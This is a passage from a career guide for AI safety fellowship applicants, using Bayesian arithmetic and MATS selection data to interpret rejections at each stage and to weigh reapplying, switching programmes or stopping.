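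If she can't find such a reader, she can give her work to a language model after she has submitted it, and the model may catch bugs, missing controls and unsupported claims. Its overall grade deserves less trust, because the composite that MATS built from a language model's grades agreed only moderately with mentors' choices, even with detailed scoring guides. She is safer asking the model for specific faults and verifying each one than asking whether the work is good enough for MATS.

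## What a rejection signals at each stage

Most rejected applicants learn how far they got and little else. To judge what that means for her readiness, an applicant has to compare how often ready and unready applicants get the same result. If both groups get it equally often, she can't infer anything about her readiness from it.

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, turns this comparison into arithmetic:

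odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if ready ÷ chance of this result if not ready).

"Ready" here means that she would do well in the programme if it took her.

### A worked example

Suppose she starts with a 30 per cent chance of being ready, and the programme selects in three stages. Applicants who reach a stage pass it with these chances:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 (mentors) |
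|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | 98% | 70% | 29% |
| Not ready | 87% | 27% | 8.5% |

The chances in this example are invented, but about as many people pass each stage as did at MATS in Summer 2026. In the example, 7.4 per cent of applicants get offers, between the 5.7 per cent who got one from MATS and the 8.6 per cent whom a stream ranked.

Of 1,000 applicants like her, 300 would be ready. Stage 1 rejects 2 per cent of the ready applicants, or 6 people, and 13 per cent of the other 700, or 91 people. Only 6 of the 97 rejected applicants are ready, so if she is rejected at this stage, her chance of being ready is 6.2 per cent. The formula gives the same answer. Her starting odds are 3 to 7, and 3/7 × 0.02/0.13 gives odds of 0.066, or a probability of 6.2 per cent.

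That leaves 294 ready applicants and 609 others. Stage 2 rejects 30 per cent of the ready applicants (88 people) and 73 per cent of the others (445), so about 17 per cent of those it rejects were ready. The mentors then see the remaining 206 ready applicants and 164 others. They reject 71 per cent of the ready applicants and 91.5 per cent of the others.

| Result | Ready | Not ready | Chance that she is ready |
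|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected at stage 1 | 6 | 91 | 6% |
| Rejected at stage 2 | 88 | 445 | 17% |
| Rejected at stage 3 | 146 | 150 | 49% |
| Offer | 60 | 14 | 81% |
| Rejected, stage unknown | 240 | 686 | 26% |

An applicant who knows only that she was rejected should lower her estimate of the chance that she is ready from 30 to 26 per cent. The change is small because 80 per cent of ready applicants are rejected too.

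### Why a rejection by the mentors can be good news

An applicant whom the mentors reject should still be more confident in her readiness than she was when she applied. Reaching the mentors raised her estimate from 30 to 56 per cent, because ready applicants get that far much more often than others do. The mentors' rejection then lowered it by seven points, to 49 per cent.

If some results would raise her estimate, others must lower it. The average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal her estimate before she hears anything. In the example, the weighted average across the four possible final results is exactly 30 per cent.

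The two changes need not be equal in size. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on this principle, gives the example of a universal law that someone mostly believes. A counterexample is unlikely but would destroy the belief, so the belief should grow slightly stronger each time none appears. The directions are reversed for a fellowship application, where an offer is unlikely and would raise her estimate by 51 points, while a rejection is likely and lowers it by four.

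### Changing the assumptions

The 49 per cent depends heavily on stage 2 being good at separating ready applicants from the rest. Suppose instead that it passes 41 per cent of each group. The same number of people still reach the mentors, and 5.6 per cent of applicants get offers, which is even closer to the MATS rate. But a stage 2 rejection now leaves the applicant at 33 per cent, slightly above her starting point, because passing stage 1 raised the estimate a little and stage 2 didn't change it. A rejection by the mentors leaves her at 27 per cent, and an offer raises her only to 62 per cent.

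The numbers of applicants at each stage are consistent with both versions, so an applicant rejected at stage 2 cannot use them to work out which is closer to the truth. She would need to know how rejected people would have performed. The language model's composite score agreed only moderately with mentors' choices, and nobody has compared it with later performance, so she could reasonably settle on any figure between 17 and 33 per cent.

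Her estimate of 6 per cent after a stage 1 rejection is just as sensitive to its assumptions. It is based on the first screen wrongly removing only 2 per cent of ready applicants. If the screen removed 5 per cent of them, her estimate would be 14 per cent.

*How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, part of the unsigned MATS analysis, comes closest to testing that screen. It compares the stage 1 model's recommendations with the streams' own choices for 9,143 pairings of an applicant with a stream they applied to. Streams ranked the applicant in 251 of the 8,340 pairings that the model recommended (3.0 per cent) and in 6 of the 803 that it recommended against (0.7 per cent). The analysis calls the model's negative recommendations "highly accurate".

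The model's recommendations against applicants would have looked accurate even if it had advised against everyone, because streams left 97 per cent of all pairings unranked. The drop in the share ranked, from 3.0 per cent overall to 0.7 per cent where the model advised against the applicant, is better evidence, though streams could see the recommendations and may have followed them. Three of the six pairings ranked against the model's advice came from a single stream, which ranked a higher share of the applicants the model had advised against (3 of 11) than of those it had favoured (22 of 152).

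More importantly, everyone in the test had passed stage 1. Only two of the pairings carry the model's lowest recommendation, so the people it thought clearly unsuitable are almost absent. No mentor reviewed the roughly 200 applicants whom the screen removed, and their real quality is unknown. (The test also counts 1,059 people at stage 3, against 804 elsewhere in the MATS analysis.)

A first-stage rejection also means much less at a programme that passes fewer applicants at that stage. *On failing to get EA jobs*, an account by someone looking for early-career work in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), reports that applicants hear things like "only 3% of applicants made it this far". Suppose 1,000 people apply and the first stage passes only 3 per cent, or 30 people, all of them ready. If 270 of the 970 rejected applicants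 are also ready, a rejected applicant still has a 28 per cent chance of being ready. It therefore helps to know how many other people were rejected before reading much into an early rejection.

### Several rejections

In the original example, a ready applicant has an 80.1 per cent chance of rejection and any other applicant has a 98.0 per cent chance. Each rejection at an unknown stage therefore multiplies the odds that she is ready by 0.817. After three, the odds are

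3/7 × 0.817³ = 0.234,

or a probability of 19 per cent. After ten, the probability is about 5 per cent.

These figures assume that each programme judges her independently, which is rarely true when they all see the same CV. In the extreme case, if one programme rejects her for a thin CV, the other two are certain to reject her for the same reason. She then learns nothing from the second and third rejections, and her estimate stays at 26 per cent.

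Suppose, more realistically, that half of all applicants, ready or not, have a CV that fails everywhere, and the other half have twice the usual chance of an offer each time. The probability that she is ready is then 22 per cent after three rejections and 21 per cent after ten. The seven extra rejections hardly change that estimate, but they make it almost certain that, if she is ready, her CV is the kind that fails everywhere. She should revise the CV, or do new work to add to it, before applying an eleventh time.

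*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, an essay that models career changes as gambles, makes the same point about jobs. Similar jobs require similar skills, so an applicant has fewer independent attempts than the number of applications suggests.

The stages at which she was rejected can matter more than the number of rejections. If she treated three rejections by mentors as independent, her estimate would rise to 83 per cent, higher than a single offer would take it. That is far too high, because it counts getting past the earlier stages as new evidence in her favour each time, when the same CV may have got her through every time. If she counts that success once and the three rejections by mentors separately, her estimate is 37 per cent, which is still above where she began.

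Someone with a string of early rejections has much less to go on. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate who has done some machine-learning research reports being turned down everywhere and unable to tell whether the experience or the approach is at fault. One reply asks for the details needed to tell: which programmes, which stage, and the CV if the rejections came at screening. *Not knowing how this ends*, written by someone who has applied for jobs, programmes and incubators, lists possible explanations, including a lack of expertise, poor choices about where to apply, and abilities that selectors can't see from the outside. Bare rejections had not ruled these out, because each would produce the same emails.

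### The case for updating little

Many people who write about rejection in this field think that applicants take it too hard. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) makes the fullest argument. It is by a researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, who knew several people who had given up on AI safety after a rejection from MATS (then called SERI MATS) or a similar programme. An application contains little information and hardly shows research taste or motivation. Reviewers also spend little time on it. First-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral programme in AI, for instance, are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Interview performance varies with the time of day, and strong candidates are sometimes rejected because of clerical errors.

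An organiser of a 2015 workshop told the author that they were probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI twice turned them down for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who by then ran the centre's evaluations project, contributed a longer list of setbacks, including a failed research internship. After that internship, she decided that technical research did not suit her.

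These cases show that a rejected applicant can still have a good career, but not how often that happens. In the worked example, 240 of every 1,000 applicants are ready but get rejected. Their stories could fill a long post, even though the selection in that example is fairly good.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, warns in *How to cope with rejection in your career* (2023) that hiring is imprecise everywhere and that people often get rejected for no good reason. *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?* goes further, calling 30 rejections very weak evidence that someone can't have an impact with their career.

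Reading too much into a rejection can keep people from applying elsewhere. Josh and Aaron's post on their job searches describes how GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rejected Aaron in 2014 and again in 2016. By their account, he waited about two years after each rejection before applying for anything else connected with effective altruism, because he thought he wouldn't be a good fit for any of it. In the terms of the worked example, he behaved as if a single rejection had taken him from 30 per cent to nearly zero.

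### The case against discounting everything

The advice to update little can turn into a habit of not updating at all. If an applicant takes an offer as proof of her ability but blames every rejection on noise, no result can lower her opinion of herself. She also breaks the rule about averages. If her estimate rises from 30 to 81 per cent after an offer but stays at 30 after a rejection, her average estimate after applying is about 34 per cent. Applying therefore makes her more confident on average, and she can repeat the effect with another application.

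The noise also affects offers. In the example, 14 of the 74 people who get one are not ready. A contributor to *Rejection thread: stories and tips* suspects that anyone who applies to enough places will eventually be hired by luck, and worries that being hired this way would deceive organisations they believe in. Their answer is that the best applicant often loses, and that sometimes they will be that applicant. That is fair, but someone who attributes a rejection to noise should be equally willing to attribute an offer to it.

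*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* goes further than most in telling people to take a refusal seriously. Its central character, Alice, is a software engineer in her thirties who is thinking of living on savings for six months while she looks for a job in AI safety. The essay advises people in her position to apply for a grant to cover the change and, if a major funder says no, to lower their estimate of their chances and not quit their current job. A refused grant differs from a refused fellowship because a funder also considers its budget and what else it could pay for. But Alice would lose income and stop her donations while she searched, so an over-optimistic estimate would harm her far more than it would harm a student who spends a few evenings on a form. According to the essay, the problem is probably less severe early in a career.

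An applicant should update only slightly after one ordinary rejection, though by more than zero, so the arithmetic favours the first group of writers on this point. The update should be larger after a rejection from a lenient first stage, or after several rejections by people who judged different work. Many of the writers who advise against taking rejection to heart do not distinguish between these cases.

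The noisy-evaluations essay does offer a way to avoid unfalsifiability, which is to get better evidence on the exact point in doubt. It suggests that someone who fears she can't do research should try some, which could show that she was right to worry. The author thinks newcomers judge themselves badly too, so an applicant who only learned to distrust the selectors would have no judgment to rely on.

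### What organisers gain by encouraging people

Programmes have their own reasons to soften a rejection. SPAR tells applicants that rejection "isn't a judgment on your potential to contribute to AI safety" or on their chances in later rounds. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* includes almost the same sentence about potential in the letter apparently meant for people who need a lot more training. It states openly that such letters are meant to stop rejected applicants from dropping out of the field.

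Telling rejected applicants that the decision does not reflect their potential is a reasonable aim, and the sentence may well be true, since a short form is a poor way to measure potential. But if strong and weak applicants both receive that sentence, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, and reading it should not change anyone's estimate of the applicant. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, written by someone whom several programmes rejected before MATS made an offer, describes how hollow it felt to read that a fellowship had been impressed by the writer's profile. It suggests that programmes write letters of recommendation for promising people they turn down, stating their specific strengths and weaknesses and the actual reason for the rejection. A programme would hesitate to sign such a letter for someone it did not think well of, so receiving one would be informative.

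Organisers also don't lose the hours and savings that unsuccessful applicants spend. The essay about Alice argues that this encourages organisers to seek as many applications as possible, whether or not the extra ones do any good. In one version of its model, where a few people are far more valuable than the rest, the field does best with about 11,600 people trying to get in, but individuals have reason to join them until there are about 178,000. The inputs are illustrative, so the size of the gap means little, but the model does show how advice that is good for each applicant could be bad for the field.

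Encouragement from organisers can still be true, but applicants should give more weight to statements that go against the organiser's interest, such as SPAR's admission that a rejection is sometimes a sign that they need to learn more before reapplying.

### Four claims a rejection might support

SPAR's reassurance and its admission can both be true, because someone can need more training now and still have plenty of potential. A rejection might be evidence about four separate claims, but it is much better evidence for some than for others.

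A rejection from a mentor often shows only that this mentor did not choose the applicant, since mentors choose for a particular project. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes rejections from Astra and the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, followed by an offer from MATS.

The claim in the worked example is that **she is not ready now**. The evidence a rejection gives for this ranges from fairly strong after a lenient first stage to almost none after the mentors have looked closely. She can also do more about this than about any of the other claims.

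A rejection is weak evidence that she is not suited to research, because selectors mostly see what she has already done. If everyone who is ready is suited to research, and so are half of those who are not ready yet, she would have a 65 per cent chance of being suited to it before applying. A rejection at an unknown stage would lower that to 63 per cent. Even a stage 1 rejection would lower it only to 53 per cent, using the original 6 per cent chance that she is ready. This assumes that selectors can't tell which unready applicants are suited to research. If they could, a rejection would be stronger evidence that she is not.

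Barnes, who has hired researchers herself, doubts that selectors can judge applicants reliably. She writes in the noisy-evaluations essay that a junior hire's speed of improvement usually matters most, and that this is harder to judge than present skill. She adds that she was very uncertain about most of her hiring decisions, even after long work trials.

A fellowship rejection is very weak evidence that she cannot contribute to AI safety, since people also contribute through policy, engineering, teaching or running organisations. One person who replied to the undergraduate had been rejected from every AI safety fellowship they applied for over at least five years, yet they advise decision-makers at large technology companies and have been cited in parliament. The author who dismissed 30 rejections was also talking about whether someone can contribute to AI safety, and on that reading the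 remark is reasonable. It would be much too strong as a statement about readiness for a particular kind of research post.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected applicants into similar groups: those who narrowly missed a place, those who need more training, those who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and those who might not be a good fit even with more training. The author complains that many organisations send all of them the same letter. Applicants then have to guess which group they are in, and anxious ones are likely to assume the worst.

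### Nobody has followed up the people who were rejected

The worked example depends on how many of the people rejected at each stage were ready and how many were not, and no programme is known to have measured either number. MATS's mentor evaluations and alumni survey cover only people it admitted. Career advice in general has the same problem, according to the essay about Alice, because it can't be checked without data on both success rates and the quality of candidates.

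A programme could look up what its rejected applicants have published or where they work, much as researchers traced hundreds of papers that NeurIPS had rejected and counted their citations. The results would be harder to interpret than citation counts, because fellows receive training, money and introductions, while some applicants give up after being rejected. If fellows were doing better five years later, part of the difference would be an effect of the decision rather than evidence that it was correct. It would be cleaner and quicker to give the work test to a hundred randomly chosen applicants who failed the first screen and have graders mark their answers without knowing who they were.

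The closest thing to a follow-up is an informal exercise by an anonymous senior researcher quoted in the noisy-evaluations essay. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety, then estimated on a ten-point scale how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now. The scores had risen by an average of 0.05 points, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

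This suggests an expert's first impression can be right on average and still miss the best people. But the researcher reconstructed the early scores from memory, knowing how things had turned out, and does not take the result too seriously. The 60 were also people the researcher had met, not people a programme had turned down.

The remaining evidence is first-hand accounts, mostly from people for whom things eventually went well. People who leave the field have less reason to write about it. *On failing to get EA jobs* originally reported mostly first-round rejections, and a later update added about nine more rejections and three acceptances.

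*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (2026) describes a former software developer's attempt to move into AI policy. The author took a master's degree to make the switch, then applied for government and think-tank jobs in the field. A year after a government placement ended, the applications had not led to a single interview, and the author gave up. Researchers and officials had kept telling them how well qualified they sounded, and they still can't reconcile that with the results. They blame both a shortage of jobs in Canada and their own lack of policy experience, but no employer gave them enough information to tell how much each had mattered. They advise readers considering the same move not to rely on their story and to look for a good survey of people who have tried it, though no such survey has turned up.

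## Whether and when to reapply

About a quarter of applicants to MATS for Summer 2026 had applied before, and as a group they did much better than first-time applicants. How much encouragement a rejected applicant can take from that depends on why the repeat applicants did better.

### How returning applicants did in Summer 2026

*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the unsigned MATS analysis, compares 567 returning applicants with 1,633 first-timers, first in the whole pool and then among empirical-track applicants who reached stream review.

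| Group | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked (95% interval) | Mean composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, returning | 567 | 86 | 15.2% (12.5 to 18.4) | 1.93 |
| Whole pool, first-time | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% (5.2 to 7.5) | 1.51 |
| Empirical stream review, returning | 278 | 72 | 25.9% (21.1 to 31.4) | 2.51 |
| Empirical stream review, first-time | 513 | 75 | 14.6% (11.8 to 17.9) | 2.44 |

In the analysis's table, returning applicants were 2.4 times as likely as other applicants to be ranked in the whole pool and still 1.8 times as likely at stream review, where the two groups' intervals don't overlap. This contradicts the stated conclusion that returning applicants gain mostly by clearing the earlier stages and that the streams hardly distinguish the two groups.

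The counts even suggest that the streams contributed more to the advantage than the earlier stages did. Of all returning applicants, 49 per cent reached stream review in the empirical track, compared with 31 per cent of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. The streams then favoured the returning group by the ratio of 1.8. (The first ratio is rough, because some people in both groups never selected the empirical track.)

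The composite score can't explain the results at the streams, because the two groups' averages there differed by only 0.07, about what half a grade in soft skills would add. Mentors evidently preferred returning applicants for something the composite mostly doesn't measure.

A similar pattern appears in British medical research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) covers 814 early-career applicants who reached the final panel at the Medical Research Council. Those who had applied to its early-career schemes before had 1.87 times the odds of an award, after adjusting for age, publications, citations and earlier funding. The unadjusted odds ratio for repeat applicants at MATS stream review is 2.04.

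### Why they might have done better

Returning applicants had higher composites than first-time applicants in the whole pool. They may have improved between attempts, or they may have been stronger all along. MATS first used the composite in Summer 2026, so there are no earlier composites to compare with the new ones.

They may also have written better applications, having seen the form before. First-hand accounts differ on how much the writing matters. The applicant in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* answered written questions for 13 mentors and got interviews with only three of them. One of the applicant's five offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had not had time to answer. The applicant in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* thought after the OpenAI interview that the essay was the main reason for the invitation. The first applicant had already worked on AI safety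 research and the second had not, so good answers may matter most for people with little else to show.

Contact with mentors is a third possible explanation for the gap. One mentor had already trained 23 of the Summer 2026 applicants, 13 of whom were ranked. Even if all 23 were returning applicants at empirical stream review, excluding them would lower the share of returning applicants who were ranked only from 25.9 to 23.1 per cent. These 23 therefore explain little of the gap, though other mentors may have known other applicants.

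The last explanation requires nobody to change at all. Suppose a programme rejects 1,000 people. Of these, 200 came close and would have a 23 per cent chance of being ranked next time, while the other 800 would have a 2 per cent chance. If everyone reapplied, 6.2 per cent would be ranked, the same as the first-timers' rate. But people who came close are more likely to try again. If 136 of them reapply and only 80 of the others do, the expected share ranked is

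(136 × 0.23 + 80 × 0.02) / 216 = 15.2 per cent.

These invented numbers reproduce the whole gap even though no applicant improves, writes better or gains contacts. They also show why 15.2 per cent is the wrong forecast for any one person, since in the example those who came close have a 23 per cent chance and everyone else has a 2 per cent chance.

The real figure is also the share who were ranked, and not everyone ranked got an offer. If two thirds of ranked returning applicants got offers, as in the whole pool, about 10 per cent of all returning applicants did.

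MATS could not separate these explanations because its form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not in which round or what stage they had reached. Someone who had turned down an offer would have ticked the same box as someone rejected at the first screen.

The analysis recommends collecting both facts in future. MATS may already have them, since the methodology notes in the overview mention application files from five rounds and an identifier for each person. Someone with access could probably match each person's old and new applications. Grading both with the same rubric would show who had improved, and comparing people who had reached the same stage would remove much of the effect of near-misses reapplying.

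### Near-misses in science funding

Research funders have tracked rejected applicants for much longer, and the best-known result is encouraging. Between 1990 and 2005, 623 junior scientists narrowly missed the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 561 narrowly won it. The two groups had similar records beforehand. Over the next five years, 16.1 per cent of the papers by the scientists who narrowly missed were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent of the papers by the narrow winners.

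However, this comparison includes only scientists who remained active in the NIH system. A narrow miss raised the chance of leaving it permanently by about 12.6 percentage points, and if weaker researchers left, those who remained would look better as a group. Removing the least successful narrow winners until the two groups had shrunk equally did not close the gap, which seemed to show that the setback itself had helped.

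Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) tested this again in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, using 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among people close to the funding line who applied again, those who had missed it had better-cited work than those who had been funded. The difference disappeared when the researchers included people who never reapplied. They suggest that rejected scientists with well-cited work are especially likely to reapply, as the near-misses do in the invented MATS example. According to one of the paper's reviewers, the setback effect seems to come from only one of the six funders.

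The evidence that rejection discourages people is stronger. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers just above and just below the cutoff score for an early-career grant. The funder applied the cutoff strictly, so chance largely decided which side of it these researchers fell on.

| | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
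| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |

A quarter of the near-misses who applied for the later grant won it. If the near-misses had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded a quarter of the time, about 15 per cent of them would have won instead of 10. They chose to compete less often, and were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad. The rest of the gap came from winners doing better when they applied, although the earlier grant had not measurably improved their publications or citations.

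The damage may be smaller elsewhere. In the larger dataset, 18 per cent of applicants just below the cutoff later won funding, compared with 20 per cent of those just above it, a difference that could be due to chance. But Traag and colleagues found that winners tended to reapply more often. One reviewer of their paper suspects that researchers take a single rejection to mean the whole agency dislikes their work, even though different reviewers will probably read their next application.

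These results apply best to a fellowship applicant whom mentors rejected at the last stage. The scientists in the threshold comparisons had all come close, whereas MATS cut most of its rejected Summer 2026 applicants before any stream reviewed them. The scientists also had doctorates and usually waited years before competing for a larger grant. A fellowship applicant can try again within months, so she gets more attempts but has less time to improve between them.

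### What to change, by stage reached

Someone rejected at a lenient first stage should first revise the application, because vague writing is the easiest fault to fix. SPAR advises applicants to replace phrases such as "ML experience" with the tools, models and projects they have used, and to name the papers or topics that guide their interests. Jacob, describing applications to Lateral Workshop, writes that thinking carefully and understanding the field can make up for a lack of experience, and suggests looking into neglected risks.

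If she still has little to describe after rewriting the form, she needs to do some work before applying again. SPAR suggests that technical applicants take the machine-learning engineering curriculum of ARENA, a training programme, and then do independent research. It says replicating published papers is a good start. It tells policy applicants to build up writing samples, for instance by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper.

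At the second stage, a finished project close to the mentors' work is probably the most useful addition, since the Summer 2026 composite discounted research from other fields. According to the overview of the MATS analysis, publication record was the most consistent signal across rounds, and references from AI safety organisations had the strongest link with selection of any kind of reference. People with these may have been stronger candidates anyway, so acquiring them won't necessarily improve an applicant's chances as much.

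One supervised project can produce relevant research, a public write-up and a referee who has seen the applicant's work. MATS recommends joining programmes such as SPAR, publishing findings and cultivating strong references. In the Winter 2027 process, empirical applicants can also be rejected at the coding or research-taste assessment. Someone who struggled with the coding should practise coding before starting another paper.

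An applicant rejected by mentors has already passed the general application stage, so the choice of streams and the stream answers deserve more attention when reapplying. The successful Autumn 2026 applicant regretted applying to nine streams and recommends three to five, preferably ones with several mentors. They answered 14 questions, writing about 1,000 words for a stream they weren't very excited about. They advise choosing a research topic that few others will write about and explaining which models to use and how intermediate results would change the plan.

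Someone who reached an interview can learn from other applicants' mistakes. Both MATS applicants spent too long on mentors' past papers, which mattered little. The one from 2024 wished they had practised coming up with research ideas instead. yeedrag had not thought about one proposal in their application for a while and was unprepared when an interviewer asked about it. The Autumn 2026 applicant had a similar experience. Rereading the application before an interview takes ten minutes and could prevent this.

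### How much time there is between rounds

Applicants rejected early have more time before the next round than those rejected late. For Winter 2027, MATS closed its general application on 6 September, scheduled central evaluations for the same month and planned to send offers by mid-November. For Summer 2026, *Applying to MATS* listed an application window of 16 December to 18 January. If the next summer round keeps those dates, someone rejected in September has about four months to prepare before applications close, compared with about two months for someone rejected in mid-November.

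That timing suits the changes each of them needs to make. Nine weeks is enough to choose new streams, practise for interviews and write up a nearly finished project. Four months leaves room for a small new project. Neither is long enough for a SPAR project, which ran from February to May last year, or for AI Safety Camp, which ran from January to April. Someone who joins either would do better to aim for the following autumn's programme, since people applied for Autumn 2026 during the summer.

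Or she can apply in January anyway. MATS encourages people to reapply and promises not to count an earlier application against them. The Summer 2026 figures show no sign of a general penalty, though they can't rule one out for particular applicants. People who applied in an earlier 2026 round could pre-fill the Winter 2027 form with their old answers, which saves time but also makes it easy to resubmit answers that failed.

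### When to try a different mentor, track or programme

Reapplying to the same mentor makes sense if something relevant has changed, for example if the applicant now has a result on the question the mentor studies. Otherwise a different mentor is a better test, because the first has already judged much the same evidence. SPAR points out that different rounds have different mentors, so a rejected applicant gets a new opportunity.

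Applicants don't always know at the start which mentors will want them. *Stream–applicant matching*, another part of the MATS analysis, examined streams that applicants added after the first form, and the overview concludes that applicants and streams are matched late. An applicant should reread the full list of streams each round instead of returning to the names she knew.

An applicant might consider changing track if her best work belongs in another one. For example, a software engineer who applied to a policy track out of concern about AI may have much stronger evidence for an empirical track. But rates were lower outside the empirical track in Summer 2026, which is a reason not to switch just to get in more easily.

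Applying to a different programme is better than reapplying when it would test something the first one didn't. yeedrag's applications in one season involved very different tests. ERA asked for a recorded five-minute answer after 30 seconds' thought, then held an hour-long interview with abstract questions about AI safety. Astra set a five-hour research exercise and an interview that began with a coding problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI let applicants choose one of three algorithms to implement. Someone who explains ideas well aloud but writes stiff essays could learn more from applying to ERA than from a third MATS application. yeedrag got offers from Astra, ERA and SPAR in the same season as a rejection from MATS.

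An applicant rejected before the mentors saw her application can use a more introductory programme both to test herself and to strengthen her next application. A place at SPAR, for example, could provide the research experience and reference that her MATS application lacked.

### People who applied again

MATS writes that it "routinely" accepts people who have applied numerous times, but does not say how many people apply numerous times without success.

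The applicant who won five acceptances in 2024 had been rejected in earlier rounds. They wondered whether they should have applied to more mentors, but concluded that the bigger problem was a lack of exciting AI safety research experience. In the successful round, mentors asked most about a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models and about evaluations, done at the research organisation METR, of how well models act autonomously, and asked little about software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. This is the clearest available case of someone changing the substance of their application between attempts, though the applicant can't know what would have happened without those projects.

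The Autumn 2026 applicant got into MATS with no machine-learning experience on their résumé, after two other programmes had rejected them. Having different selectors may have mattered more than any change in the applicant.

Both accounts are by people who succeeded, and people write about their successes more often than their failures. *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, a post by an undergraduate, is one exception. Nobody knows how many people with similar histories never post about them.

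### A decision with numbers

Suppose MATS rejects an applicant at the second stage in September. She has a good paper from another field but little AI safety work, and she is deciding what to do before January. A complete MATS application would take her about 27 hours: three for the form, six for the assessments, twelve for stream answers and six for interviews. The Autumn 2026 applicant recommends the last two figures.

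She would only spend the later hours if she got that far. If she reapplies without changes, she puts her chances at 95 per cent for reaching the assessments, 25 per cent for the streams, 12 per cent for an interview and 2 per cent for an offer. Her expected time is

3 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.12 × 6 = 12.4 hours.

She could instead spend 60 hours on a small alignment project before reapplying. She thinks this would raise her chances to 45 per cent for the streams, 25 per cent for an interview and 6 per cent for an offer. A third option is to apply to SPAR, which took yeedrag nine hours, including interviews. She estimates her chance there at 15 per cent, a little under the rate for people who applied to three to five projects.

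| Option | Expected hours | Chance of a place | Hours per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, unchanged | 12.4 | 2% | 6.2 |
| MATS, after a 60-hour project | 75.6 | 6% | 12.6 |
| SPAR | 9 | 15% | 0.6 |

At these odds, reapplying to MATS with the same application makes sense only if she would give up more than about 620 hours of spare time for a place, which is more than the 480 hours the programme lasts. Applying to SPAR is a better use of her next few evenings unless she values a MATS place more than ten times as highly as a SPAR place. She might value it several times as highly, since MATS is full-time and paid, but ten times is a lot when SPAR could help fix her main weakness.

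The project looks inefficient if she uses it only once, because it takes about 63 extra hours to raise her chances by four percentage points. If it improved her chances by the same amount in four applications, the time required would fall to about 4.5 hours per point, less than for the unchanged application. The project would also give her some research experience, which filling out forms doesn't.

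Her probabilities are guesses, and the choice between the two MATS options is sensitive to them. If the project raised her chance of an offer only from 2 to 3 per cent, she would have to apply far more than four times for it to be worth the time. SPAR's advantage is less sensitive to her guesses. Even if her chance there were only 5 per cent, she would spend 1.8 hours per percentage point. She should apply to SPAR first, and submit the MATS form in January only if she can spare the time or has something new to put in it.

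### When to stop

Repeated rejections are seldom strong enough evidence on their own to settle whether to stop. Suppose the applicant finishes her project but isn't sure it addressed her real weakness. If it did, she has a 45 per cent chance of reaching the streams in each round, and if it didn't, she still has 25 per cent. Starting from even odds that it helped, two failures to reach them would leave a 35 per cent chance that it did:

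0.55² / (0.55² + 0.75²) = 0.35.

Four failures, which would take more than a year of MATS rounds, would still leave 22 per cent.

She will usually have to decide by comparing the time another attempt would take with what else she could do with it. Before reapplying, she can set a limit, such as three more rounds or 50 hours, and commit to adding something new to each application. If she makes real additions for two rounds and still doesn't get past the stage where she was rejected before, she should ask an experienced researcher to assess her work before spending evenings and weekends on a third.

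She should also stop if she would no longer accept a place. The Autumn 2026 applicant had a few days to accept, and had to cancel housing and leave a master's programme that was about to begin. The applicant with five acceptances in 2024 turned them all down for another opportunity. A job or doctorate that provides supervised research may already offer most of what she wanted from the fellowship.

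Stopping after a single late-stage rejection is harder to justify. She has shown she can pass the earlier stages, most of her application is written, and different mentors may be available in a few months.
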